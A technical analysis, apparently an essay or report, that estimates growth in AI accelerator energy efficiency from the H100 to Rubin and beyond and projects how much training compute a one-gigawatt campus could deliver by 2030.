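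The FP32 estimate is low because it leaves out tensor cores, which on the H100 do 16-bit arithmetic about 15 times as fast as the chip does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The estimate from Del Sozzo and colleagues is high because they join the 32-bit speeds of older GPUs to the tensor-core speeds of newer ones. They argue that a measure of progress should include the switch to tensor cores. That is reasonable for describing the past, but the switch was a one-time gain.

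According to Zheng and colleagues, a trillion 16-bit operations took 14.14 joules on the P100 of 2016, 1.28 on the A100 of 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 of 2024. Efficiency therefore grew by about 82% a year in the first four years, when tensor cores arrived, and about 30% a year in the next four.

Dividing their two trends, 1.72 by 1.45, gives 1.19, so shorter number formats added about 19% a year on top of the 16-bit trend. Going from 16 bits to 4 in eight years would give the same rate if speed doubled with each halving.

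The supercomputer trend of 34% has a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 43%, which includes Epoch AI's 40%. Pilz and colleagues attribute nearly all the gain to newer chips, since better cooling and power conversion added less than 5% a year. However, they often estimated a site's power from its chips by assuming a fixed ratio between chip power and IT power, so their method could miss savings in the rest of the IT equipment.

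Google's chips are a useful check because NVIDIA had no part in their design. From TPU v2 to Ironwood, efficiency rose about 15-fold with both chips measured in BF16, or 29-fold if 16-bit speed on the first is compared with 8-bit speed on the last. Progress was very uneven. Efficiency rose only 6% between the TPU v4 of 2021 and the TPU v5p of 2023, then 2.8-fold in BF16 with Ironwood two years later.

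Epoch AI's newest estimate of energy efficiency growth is inconsistent. *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated on 18 November 2026, gives an improvement of roughly 40% a year and a doubling time of about 2.7 years. At 40% a year, efficiency would double in 2.1 years, and a doubling time of 2.7 years implies growth of only 29% a year. The page's example is a B200 that delivers about three times the A100's computation per watt after four years. That is growth of about 32% a year, which fits the slower rate better.

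### One pair of chips, four growth rates

In FP8, the H100 does 2.83 trillion operations per joule and Rubin at full power does 7.61 trillion, 2.69 times as many. The two chips began shipping about four years apart, so efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.28 a year (the fourth root of 2.69).

| Format on the H100 and on Rubin | Total gain at 2,300 W | Per year at 2,300 W | Per year at 1,800 W, at most |
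|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 on both | 1.2 | 5% | 12% |
| FP8 on both | 2.7 | 28% | 36% |
| FP8, then NVFP4 | 5.4 | 52% | 62% |
| BF16, then NVFP4 | 10.8 | 81% | 93% |

Any of these rates could accurately describe NVIDIA's progress. The 81% rate applies to a developer who trained in BF16 in 2022 and now trains entirely in NVFP4, but that developer can't make the same switch again.

Epoch AI now avoids the problem in its price trend by counting bit-operations, the same weighting that US export controls use. By this measure, efficiency improves by 28% a year from the H100 to Rubin, whether Rubin runs in FP8 or NVFP4, because halving the number of bits exactly doubles its speed. Computation per dollar, in the same unit, grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, computation per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell.

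Efficiency has grown faster for the whole machine than for the chip. Total power per GPU rose by a factor of 2.5, from 1,275 watts in an H100 server to 3,150 in a Vera Rubin rack, while the power of the GPU alone rose by a factor of 3.3. FP8 efficiency therefore improved by 38% a year for the machine and 28% for the chip. Much less of this gain remains, because the GPUs already use 73% of the Rubin rack's power. Eliminating all other power use in the rack would bring a one-time efficiency gain of only 37%.

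### Where further gains could come from

**New manufacturing processes.** Dally credited manufacturing with a 2.5-fold gain over ten years, or about 10% a year. TSMC advertises larger gains for its next steps, with 25 to 30% less power at the same speed for its 2-nanometre process than for its 3-nanometre one, and another 15 to 20% less for A16, the process after that. Together these would allow 1.6 to 1.8 times as many operations per joule in the logic circuits, but not in the memory or the links.

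Transistors are also getting harder to shrink. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an industry roadmap in which the spacing between transistor gates falls only from 48 nanometres in a 3-nanometre process to 38 by 2037. The capacitance of a centimetre of on-chip wire has stayed at about 2 picofarads since 2007, so wires save energy only by getting shorter. Dally's 10% a year seems the best estimate of efficiency gains from manufacturing, or perhaps 20% if most of TSMC's promised savings reach the finished chip.

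The same roadmap projects that voltage will fall from about 0.7 volts to 0.6. Dynamic energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so this would cut it by 27%. Over the decade or so that the roadmap covers, that adds 2 to 3% a year to efficiency, and TSMC's figures probably include part of it already. Circuits can work at much lower voltages. Ho and colleagues cite a multiplier that used the least energy at about 0.2 volts, but transistors are so slow at that voltage that a chip would need far more silicon to reach the same speed. Some researchers put the practical minimum at 0.5 volts.

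**Memory.** Ho and colleagues estimate that fetching one bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules, over 30 times the energy of a 16-bit operation. Even at the 3 picojoules per bit assumed earlier, Rubin's memory traffic uses up to 530 of the package's 2,300 watts. Halving the energy per bit would free up to 265 watts, enough for about 13% more operations per joule, or 3% a year over four years.

Chip designers may use that saving for more bandwidth instead. Memory bandwidth per watt has grown 19% a year in NVIDIA's fastest GPUs, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, yet memory takes a larger share of the power budget in Rubin than in the H100.

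**Links and co-packaged optics.** *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) concludes that the throughput of links can keep rising but their energy efficiency is far harder to improve. The main exception is co-packaged optics, which uses about 70% less power than separate transceivers. Each Rubin GPU has 1.6 terabits per second of bandwidth to other racks. In a network with three layers of switches, that takes 12 transceivers of 0.8 terabits per second each, which together draw about 200 watts. Saving 70% of that would free 140 watts, about 3% of the 4,340 watts of site power per GPU in Supermicro's design. This would be a one-time gain for the site and would not change the chip's own FLOP per joule.

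**Formats below 4 bits.** Chipmakers went from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and two more would reach the minimum of one bit. A 2-bit number can take only four values. Scaling factors would also limit the savings. NVFP4 averages 4.5 bits per value with its scaling factors, so a 2-bit format with the same scaling would average 2.5 and cut memory traffic by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2. The circuits that add up the products would hardly shrink, as with NVFP4.

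The loss of quality is a bigger obstacle. An NVFP4 operation in training is already worth only about 0.7 to 0.9 of a BF16 one. If 2-bit arithmetic ran twice as fast as 4-bit but each operation were worth less than half as much, switching would slow training down. Del Sozzo and colleagues call further gains from shorter formats implausible, and Epoch AI sees little or no room left for them. Rubin's 3-bit mode doesn't change this, because it shortens only the stored weights. The best estimate is that formats below 4 bits will bring no gain for large training runs by 2030.

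### Rubin Ultra and Feynman

Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027, will probably add little efficiency. In March 2025 NVIDIA advertised 100 PFLOP/s of 4-bit inference for the four-die package, twice its figure for Rubin. If Rubin Ultra draws the 3,600 watts that analysts expect, its rating per watt would equal Rubin's at 1,800 watts and exceed Rubin's at 2,300 watts by 28%. The same goes for a two-die version. NVIDIA has not announced a newer manufacturing process or wider tensor cores for Rubin Ultra.

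Rubin Ultra will also have the same NVLink bandwidth as Rubin, 14.4 terabits per second in each direction (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026, *Nvidia*).

Feynman, on the roadmap for 2028, is a bigger change. According to Patel and colleagues, it combines several new technologies:

- TSMC's A16 process, with backside power.
- Hybrid bonding, which joins stacked chips through direct copper contacts, so data travels micrometres instead of millimetres.
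- Custom high-bandwidth memory.
- Co-packaged optics, at least between racks. Huang described the largest planned system, with 1,152 GPUs in eight Kyber racks, as "all CPO", but the analysts expect copper inside each rack.

NVIDIA has not published Feynman's speed, power or efficiency. If the A16 process delivered TSMC's full savings across the whole chip, Feynman would do 1.6 to 1.8 times as many operations per joule as Rubin, a gain of 25 to 34% a year over two years. Memory and links will benefit less from the process, while stacking and any further widening of the tensor cores could add to the gain. The Kyber delay affects the rack more than it affects these estimates.

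### Physical limits

The most basic limit comes from Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer of IBM published in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

**minimum energy = k × T × ln 2**

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature the result is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A multiplier that needed only 30 such erasures per operation could do about 10^19 FLOP per joule, several hundred thousand times as many as Rubin does in NVFP4.

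No ordinary chip can get close to that. A transistor that switched on so little energy would make constant errors from thermal noise, and its wires need energy too. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated the limit for CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in practically all of today's processors. They added up two costs for a 4-bit operation:

**energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)**

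They gave each quantity a range that an ideally efficient future chip might reach:

| Quantity | Optimistic end | Pessimistic end |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^−20 J | 10^−18 J |
| Transistor switches per FLOP, each charging one wire | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 20 pF per metre | 200 pF per metre |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

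The minimum of 30 switches comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. The maximum allows for the control circuits of a real processor. Leakage was too small to matter in most cases.

If every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the switches and the wires each use about 5 × 10^−17 joules per FLOP, which gives roughly 9 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. The study instead drew many random combinations from the ranges, allowing for correlations between the quantities. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, lower than the simple calculation because in most draws the larger of the two energies makes up most of the total. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

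Ho and colleagues put this limit at 207 times the efficiency of the H100. To compare a 4-bit limit with a 16-bit rating, they applied the square rule, under which a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. On Rubin the ratio is only 8.75. The limit is therefore about 170 times Rubin's efficiency at full power by its BF16 rating and 310 times by its NVFP4 rating.

The estimate is probably optimistic about real systems, because it assumes that wires are typically as short as those inside an arithmetic unit, which leaves out most of the energy used to fetch data from memory. Real chips also have a lot of other circuitry. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs around 4,800. Even if only a third of the H100's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that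 is about ten times as many as the bare multipliers would need.

The limit is too far away to matter by 2030. At 40% growth a year, Rubin's NVFP4 efficiency would take 17 years to reach the central estimate. Even if the true limit were two standard deviations lower, it would still be 7 to 12 times Rubin's current efficiency.

Other kinds of hardware might be more efficient. The estimate excludes analogue and optical computing, circuits that calculate inside the memory, and reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy they use instead of turning it into heat. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) argues that future AI will need accelerators that go beyond digital CMOS. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* estimates that the human brain does 4 × 10^16 operations per joule, about nine times the CMOS limit,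 though it's unclear how a brain's operations compare with a chip's. None of these technologies is on NVIDIA's roadmap, so a large training site is unlikely to use them by 2030.

### Three growth rates to 2030

The rates below apply to the dense peak FLOP per joule of the best accelerators on sale, starting from Rubin in late 2026, with the number format fixed at either FP8 or NVFP4. The rates exclude the further doubling of the peak that a developer gets by moving from FP8 to NVFP4.

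| Case | Growth per year | Gain by late 2028 | Gain by late 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Middle | 25% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Fast | 40% | 2.0 | 3.8 |

In the slow case, only manufacturing improves, at the pace Dally found for the past decade. This can happen, as it did with BF16, whose efficiency rose by just 5 to 12% a year from the H100 to Rubin while NVIDIA put its effort into shorter formats. Higher power limits could have the same effect if NVIDIA keeps trading efficiency for speed per package.

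The middle rate is slightly below the 28% for FP8 over the same four years and the 30% for 16-bit arithmetic from the A100 to the B200. It is lower because part of the recent FP8 gain came from widening the tensor cores only for short formats, and NVIDIA may gain less from doing that again. The middle rate would require Feynman to be about 1.6 times as efficient as Rubin, which is plausible with the A16 process, more efficient data movement and some design improvements.

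The fast rate assumes that efficiency keeps improving in line with Epoch AI's trend of 40% a year and Google's past gains in BF16. Feynman would have to double Rubin's efficiency in 2028, and its successor would have to double it again in 2030, without moving to a lower-precision number format. Ironwood's improvement over the TPU v5p shows that one generation can gain that much. Two such gains in a row would be unusual, especially since memory and links improve more slowly than arithmetic.

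A site's efficiency gain depends on when its owner buys the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and the owner usually installs accelerators in stages. A campus completed in 2030 could therefore contain many chips from 2028 or 2029. At the middle rate, chips bought in late 2028 would be 1.6 times as efficient as Rubin, not 2.4 times.

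## Training compute from a one-gigawatt campus by 2030

A one-gigawatt campus full of Rubin accelerators could do about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP of 8-bit training in 100 days. That is 30 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest publicly known training run. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With the accelerators of late 2030, a one-gigawatt campus would do roughly 2 to 6 × 10^28 FLOP in the same 100 days. Forecasts of the largest run in 2030 are higher, at 1 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP, and a run of that size would take several gigawatts, many more days, or both.

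### The calculation

Site power per accelerator is taken here as 1.3 times the rated power of a server or rack divided by its number of GPUs. The ratio allows 14% for networking, storage and other servers, and a PUE of 1.14. It is the same for the H100, the GB200 and Rubin, so any difference in the results comes from the chips and racks, not from the building. For Rubin under Max-P, in FP8 at 40% utilisation:

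- Site power per GPU: 3,150 W × 1.3 = 4,095 W
- Number of GPUs: 10^9 W ÷ 4,095 W ≈ 244,000
- Peak speed: 244,000 × 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s
- Useful speed: 4.3 × 10^21 × 0.4 ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s
- Training compute: 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP

| Accelerator | Site watts per GPU | GPUs in one gigawatt | BF16, FLOP in 100 days | FP8, FLOP in 100 days |
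|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,660 | 603,000 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 4.1 × 10^27 |
| GB200 | 2,380 | 420,000 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 7.3 × 10^27 |
| Rubin, Max-P | 4,095 | 244,000 | 3.4 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^28 |

In BF16, replacing GB200 racks with Rubin would lower the campus's output by 7%. In FP8 it would double it.

NVIDIA's 100-megawatt design, multiplied by ten, would give 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP in FP8, but it relies on power sharing that helps training little.

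### Utilisation in 8-bit runs

Forty percent utilisation is realistic for 16-bit training. According to Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s in 72 days. At their peak dense BF16 rate, those GPUs would have done 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so utilisation was about 41%.

Developers publish much less about 8-bit runs. DeepSeek reported that pre-training DeepSeek-V3, mostly in FP8, took 2.66 million hours on H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 with slower links for the Chinese market. For 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, that is 17% of the FP8 peak, or 35% of the BF16 peak. High utilization was hard to reach because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, which sends a lot of data over the links that are slower on the H800. A reader commenting on *My picture of the present in AI* assumes 40% utilization for FP8 runs at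 leading companies in 2026.

Amdahl's law suggests that 40% utilisation will be hard to reach on Rubin in FP8. If a BF16 run reaches 40% and spends 80% of its time on matrix multiplications, switching to FP8 makes those multiplications 4.4 times as fast but the whole training step only 2.6 times as fast. Utilisation then falls to 24%, and the campus does 8.8 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 1.5 × 10^28. On the GB200, where FP8 is only twice as fast as BF16, utilisation falls to 33%. Rubin's FP8 advantage over the GB200 therefore shrinks from a factor of 2 to about 1.5.

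For Rubin in FP8, utilisation of 20 to 35% therefore seems more likely than 40%. The projections below still use 40% because Epoch AI's forecast scales up from the Llama run and so assumes the same utilisation.

### Newest chips in 2028 and 2030

The next table applies the slow, middle and fast growth rates for accelerator efficiency to Rubin's 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP. It assumes that the operator fills the whole gigawatt with the best chips on sale and trains in FP8, and that the ratio of site power to chip power stays the same as with Rubin.

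| Efficiency growth per year | Chips of late 2028 | Chips of late 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 25% | 2.3 × 10^28 | 3.6 × 10^28 |
| 40% | 2.9 × 10^28 | 5.7 × 10^28 |

Moving from FP8 to NVFP4 could increase the number of operations by up to two-thirds, based on the earlier estimate from Amdahl's law, though each operation would improve the model slightly less.

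The last column is generous for a forecast "by 2030". A 100-day run on chips delivered in late 2030 would finish in 2031.

### A campus with chips of different ages

Accelerators typically stay in service for four to six years, so the average efficiency of a campus lags behind that of the newest chip.

Take a campus that opens in late 2026 with nothing but Rubin, and whose owner gives a third of the power to new chips every two years. By the end of 2030 it has a third of its power in chips from 2026, a third in chips from 2028 and a third in chips from 2030. Because the shares are shares of power, the campus's efficiency is the plain average of the three. With Rubin as 1 and growth of 25% a year:

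(1 + 1.56 + 2.44) ÷ 3 = 1.67

The campus is 1.67 times as efficient as it was in 2026, while the newest chips are 2.44 times as efficient as the campus was then. The campus is therefore 32% less efficient than the newest chips, which puts it about 1.7 years behind them.

| Efficiency growth per year | Just before the 2030 refresh | Just after it | All chips from late 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP |
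| 25% | 1.8 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 3.6 × 10^28 |
| 40% | 2.0 × 10^28 | 3.3 × 10^28 | 5.7 × 10^28 |

A run in the spring or summer of 2030, before the refresh, would reach between 1.6 and 2.0 × 10^28 FLOP. The growth rate hardly affects this because two-thirds of the power still goes to Rubin. An owner who replaces the chips that use half the power every two years, so that each chip lasts four years, would reach 3.0 × 10^28 FLOP after the 2030 refresh at the middle growth rate.

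Faster replacement is expensive. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size and cost of data centres estimates that servers and networks cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power. A one-gigawatt site with a PUE of 1.14 has about 0.88 gigawatts of IT power, so replacing a third of its servers and networks costs around $7.6 billion, and replacing all of them costs $23 billion.

On a mixed campus, the older GPUs would also slow a synchronised run unless the operator gave them less work, and they may not support the same formats as well as the newer ones. After the 2030 refresh, the newest GPUs would use a third of the power and supply 49% of the campus's FLOP/s. The owner might train on those GPUs alone and use the rest for inference, but the run would then get only 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, less than the campus could do when it opened.

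The fleets of growing companies are much younger than this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew about 17-fold over the same two years, so compute per watt rose by about a third a year. A company that triples its power every year always has two-thirds of it in chips less than a year old, a benefit that a campus of fixed size does not get. The growth in compute per watt is also partly a product of the method, because Epoch AI calculated OpenAI's computing power from its electrical power.

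### Which assumptions matter most

The estimate of 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP assumes a full gigawatt of chips from late 2030, growth of 25% a year, FP8, 40% utilisation and 100 days. Each row below changes only one of these assumptions.

| Assumption | Range | Result, in 10^28 FLOP | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | BF16 to NVFP4 | 0.8 to 6.0 | 7.3 |
| Share of the campus used by the run | 20% to 100% | 0.7 to 3.6 | 5.0 |
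| Run length | 60 to 260 days | 2.2 to 9.4 | 4.3 |
| Efficiency growth per year | 10% to 40% | 2.2 to 5.7 | 2.6 |
| Utilisation | 20% to 50% | 1.8 to 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Age of the chips | just before a refresh to all new | 1.8 to 3.6 | 2.1 |
| PUE | 1.1 to 1.4 | 2.9 to 3.7 | 1.3 |

Number format has the widest range, but most of that range comes from BF16, which a developer of very large models is unlikely to choose in 2030. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs already use 8-bit arithmetic. The factor between FP8 and NVFP4 is only 1.7, so the largest unknowns are the share of the campus devoted to the run and the length of the run, both of which are business decisions. The building's overhead has the smallest effect.

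The lower end of the range for run length comes from Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025), which cites accounts that frontier runs have settled at around two months. For the upper end, Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about 8.6 months are a mistake, because a developer who waits can start with better hardware and methods.

The estimate assumes that a training run has to end on a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the run more time, T, but means using older technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is highest when T = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at a factor of 3 a year and growth in computation per dollar at a factor of 1.35, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40 per year and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The result depends mostly on algorithmic progress, for which Epoch AI gives a range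 of a factor of 2 to 6 a year.

### The largest campuses in late 2026

Gigawatt campuses already exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists sites by IT power, which it infers from permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment. About 80% of its estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI also tracks each site's computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total peak dense FP8 throughput.

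| Campus | IT power, November 2026 | Computing power, 2026 | Planned IT power | Planned computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 0.8 million H100s in June | 1,925 MW in 2028 | 1.7 million H100s |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 946 MW | 1.5 million | 1,531 MW in 2027 | not given |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1.0 million | not in the top five | not given |
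| Hyperion (Meta) | under construction | none | 1,632 MW in 2028 | 3.7 million |

The figure of 1.5 million is the computing power Epoch AI (2026) gives for the largest known AI data centre, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* identifies as Colossus 2. Such a site could perform 1.0 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days of FP8 training at 40% utilisation.

The planned Hyperion would have 2.6 times as much computing power per gigawatt of IT power as the planned New Carlisle, because Amazon has filled New Carlisle with its own Trainium accelerators. Hyperion's 2.3 million H100 equivalents per gigawatt are close to the 2.5 million that Rubin racks would provide by the calculation above. Colossus 2 has about 30% more computing power than GB200 racks could deliver on 946 megawatts, though that difference is within the error of the power estimate.

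Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is the largest of the listed planned sites, at 2,263 megawatts of IT power in 2028. Filled with Rubin accelerators, it could perform 3.8 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

### How much of a campus one run uses

The largest runs of 2026 probably used well under a gigawatt. Anthropic has not published the training compute of Mythos, but a comment under *My picture of the present in AI* estimates it by assuming what share of the company's chips the run used. About 300 megawatts of H100s or Trainium 2 chips provide 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s in FP8, which gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP over three months at 40% utilisation. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) uses the same figure for the largest model of 2026. A gigawatt of GB200s could do that much training in 18 days.

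Operators divide large sites among many jobs and even among companies. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2: SpaceX's AI division, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic. According to the blogger alby13 (2026), Elon Musk said in the spring that the site was training seven models at once, and that the first stage of training for the largest, with 10 trillion parameters, would take about two months. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with how research companies use compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

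A company could concentrate its computing capacity on one model for a few months if it thought the model was worth it. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI assumes that a developer might put as much as 80% of its capacity into a single run at the start. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* projected in 2025 that, if the trend continued, the largest run in 2027 could use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, slightly more than a full gigawatt of Rubin accelerators would provide.

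### Forecasts of the largest run in 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of 2 × 10^29 FLOP extrapolates the growth of training compute at a factor of 4 a year. It then works out the power by comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, whose cluster needed 27 megawatts:

1. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large.
2. More efficient hardware would reduce the power by a factor of 4, and moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic by another factor of 2.
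3. Training for three times as long would reduce it by a factor of 3.
4. The run would therefore need 5,000 ÷ 24, or about 200 times as much power as Llama's, which is roughly 6 gigawatts.

Rubin already provides most of the eightfold hardware gain that Epoch AI expected by 2030. At equal utilisation, Rubin in FP8 does 7.2 times as much training per site watt as the H100 in BF16. Epoch AI had assumed that FP8 would be twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, but on Rubin it is 4.4 times as fast.

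Later forecasts mostly kept the scale and raised the power.

| Forecast | Training compute or speed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | about 6 GW |
| Pilz and colleagues, for June 2030 | 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s peak in 16-bit | 9 GW |
| Epoch AI with EPRI | not given | 4 to 16 GW |
| *AI in 2030*, 2025 | 10^29 FLOP | about 10 GW |
| Nesov, for 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP | not given |

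Pilz and colleagues forecast the performance of the leading supercomputer rather than the compute used in a training run. At 40% utilisation, their machine would do 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI made its forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts with EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry, and expected training runs to lengthen by only 10 to 20% a year.

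The compute and power figures in *AI in 2030* are hard to reconcile with current hardware. Together they imply 10^28 FLOP per gigawatt, which is less than Rubin can do in 100 days. *AI in 2030* extrapolated compute and power separately, so the two figures need not be consistent. Under pessimistic assumptions, a 60-day run at 24% utilisation on a campus with chips of three ages would give a similar result, 0.9 × 10^28 FLOP per gigawatt in late 2030. Under the earlier projection's more favourable assumptions, 10^29 FLOP would take less than 3 gigawatts.

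### How much growth efficiency can supply

The next table starts from the estimated run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP on 300 megawatts. It splits the growth in compute to 2030 into what better chips provide at the middle rate and what must come from more power or more time.

| | Run of 10^29 FLOP | Run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over the 2026 run | 77 times | 154 times |
| From efficiency, all chips from late 2030 | 7.8 times | 7.8 times |
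| Left for power and time | 10 times | 20 times |
| Power needed for a three-month run | 3 GW | 6 GW |
| From efficiency, chips of three ages | 5.3 times | 5.3 times |
| Power needed for a three-month run | 4.3 GW | 8.6 GW |

Buyers can already switch from the chips used in the 2026 run to Rubin, which accounts for a factor of 3.2 in the 7.8-fold gain. Only the remaining factor of 2.4 depends on future designs.

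Efficiency contributes far less if training compute keeps growing at its recent pace, which Epoch AI now estimates at 5-fold a year. If efficiency rises 25% a year and run lengths 15%, power would have to grow 3.5-fold a year, from 300 megawatts in 2026 to about 44 gigawatts in 2030. That would match the top of the range Epoch AI considered possible for a network of sites across the United States. The trend will almost certainly slow before then.

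A longer training run needs less power to reach the same total compute. A run of six months would halve the power requirement, and one of 8.6 months would cut it by almost two-thirds, but the resulting model would be built with older methods.

Linking sites is the other way to exceed the power of one campus. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI estimated that a distributed network could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts, with a best guess of about 8 for the best-equipped company. The method relies on each site processing its own part of a batch and exchanging gradients with the others only once per step. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop. An exchange takes two trips, so it adds 110 milliseconds, which is small for steps that last several seconds.

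Bandwidth is the harder part. Exchanging 8-bit gradients for a model with 16 trillion parameters takes about 5 seconds through a single 51.2-terabit-per-second switch. Epoch AI expected operators to use many switches per link and reach 4 to 20 petabits per second by 2030, enough for runs of at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Google has already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres.

### Power, chips, money or data

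Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that power would probably be the first constraint to limit training compute, followed by chip manufacturing. Pilz and colleagues agree about power. Their figure of 9 gigawatts equals the output of nine nuclear reactors and is more than any existing industrial site uses. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that very large sites take longer to build, so compute growth should slow as sites get bigger.

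The record since then is somewhat better than those arguments suggest. The article on lead times expected Hyperion to be complete in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's current list gives 2028. *AI in 2030* finds no power constraint that would stop growth before 2030, since companies can use solar panels with batteries or gas turbines without waiting for a grid connection. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* argues that a national project in the United States could do a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 within the limits on power, if it pooled the country's private computing resources. On this view, electricity in one place for one company is scarcer than electricity overall.

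Chips limited the largest runs in the recent past. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of pre-training partly to companies running out of GPUs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has since grown quickly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI's computing power grew faster, quadrupling in both 2024 and 2025, but a company can outgrow the industry only while its share of all chips keeps rising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI's growth in gigawatts would have slowed by then from 3-fold to 2.5-fold a year.

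A 6-gigawatt system for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost about $200 billion at Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including buildings. The four largest cloud companies spent a total of $413 billion on capital investment in 2025, and Quartz (2026) cites projections of $600 to $700 billion for 2026. They could pay for such a system, but OpenAI planned to spend only about $50 billion on computing in 2026. *AI in 2030* calls continued investment the largest uncertainty in its forecast. Electricity would cost much less, at about $190 million per gigawatt for 100 days if the price is 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

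Data could become a constraint even for a single gigawatt. By the Chinchilla rule, a widely used result from Google DeepMind, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter to make the best use of a given amount of compute. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the optimal number of tokens is the square root of (20/6 × compute). For 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP, that is about 350 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the whole indexed web contains around 500 trillion.

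Mixture-of-experts models need more training data. Nesov assumes 240 tokens per active parameter for a model that uses one-thirtieth of its parameters at a time, so the same run would need 1,200 trillion tokens. Nesov expects training data to fall short from 2027 onwards, and the largest model of 2031 to train on its data about four times.

This limit is less strict than the others, because developers can make more data. Epoch AI's estimate for 2030, including images, video and sound, ranges from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model generates most of its own training text. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 turned tens of millions of human-written tokens into trillions. It is not yet clear how far such data can replace new human writing, and a developer who doubts that it can would have little reason to use a whole gigawatt for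 100 days on one run.
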